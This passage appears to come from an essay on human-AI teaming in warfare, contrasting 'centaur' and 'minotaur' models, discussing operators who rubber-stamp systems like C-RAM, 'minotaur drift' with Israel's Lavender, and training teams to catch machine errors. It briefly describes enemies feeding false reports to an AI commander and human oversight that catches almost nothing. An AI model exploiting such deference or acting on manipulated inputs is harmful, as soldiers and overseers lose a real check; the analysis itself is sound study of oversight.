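Sparrow's alternative to the centaur is the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predict in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that AI will increasingly direct people, because AI is improving faster at planning than robots are at moving through mud, clearing buildings or loading guns. Amazon's warehouse software already tells workers which goods to collect and where to find them. A military counterpart would be a gun crew that hauls and loads a weapon while software picks the targets.

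This can happen without anyone giving the machine formal authority. Once its advice is usually right and draws on more sensors than a soldier has, ignoring it will seem reckless, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the advice to have the force of an order. They suspect that Phalanx and C-RAM are already minotaurs, because operators are unlikely to overrule them. If so, c is close to zero, and a C-RAM crew that approves every shot would add delay and catch almost no errors, which is worse than a real check or no check.

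Sparrow and Henschke also predict that minotaurs will defeat centaurs, because faster combat will force armies to hand decisions to AI. They give little weight to the possibility that an enemy will feed the AI false reports. An AI commander that acted on a false report could send a whole force to the wrong place, repeating the shared failure of the 100 drones on a larger scale. The soldiers might see that the order made no sense, and Scharre counts the ability to ignore such an order as a human strength. But soldiers who have learned to trust the AI may obey anyway.

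Another set of objections is moral, that a machine that sends people to their deaths may be treating them merely as tools or exercising arbitrary power over them. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals do much the same, and that minotaurs could save soldiers' lives by finding threats sooner. They still feel that something is wrong with giving a machine this authority, and they leave the conflict unresolved. They also admit that the contrast with centaurs is overstated, since an AI that directs a squad may be under a human officer's command.

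William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, accept the danger but not the conclusion. They call the gradual handover of authority to machines "minotaur drift", and would rule it out in strategic decisions and allow it at lower levels only when commanders deliberately choose it. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza. They argue that the people meant to supervise Lavender handed their decisions over to it, but give no figures for how often operators rejected its proposals.

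Barry and Wilcox also want armies to use deterministic AI, which gives the same answer to the same question. This predictability is sensible for calculating how much fuel a brigade needs, but it is a drawback against an enemy who experiments to learn how the system responds.

### Improving the team instead of the machine

Both camps make predictions about machines that are changing quickly. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that stubborn pessimism about the technology is no easier to defend than blind optimism. People's abilities can change too. Sparrow warned in the podcast that commanders who hand their decisions to machines will lose the skill to make them themselves, so c could fall over time even if the software stayed the same.

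Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, suggests a practical way to raise it. He points out that experiments have repeatedly found that an AI's explanations make people defer to it more without making the team more accurate. He would instead have soldiers practise with prototypes until they learn where the machine tends to fail, and would build machines that are good at what people are bad at. A bomb detector that finds only the few devices people always miss may help a team more than one that finds many obvious ones.

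The same reasoning applies to decoys. A team accepts a decoy with probability m(1 − c), where m is the chance that the software accepts it and c is the chance that the person then rejects it. If the software accepts 60 per cent of decoys and the person rejects half of those, 30 per cent get past both. Better software might accept only 40 per cent, but if those are the most lifelike decoys and the person rejects just a fifth of them, 32 per cent get past both. A buyer who tested only the software would therefore choose the version that lets slightly more decoys past the team.
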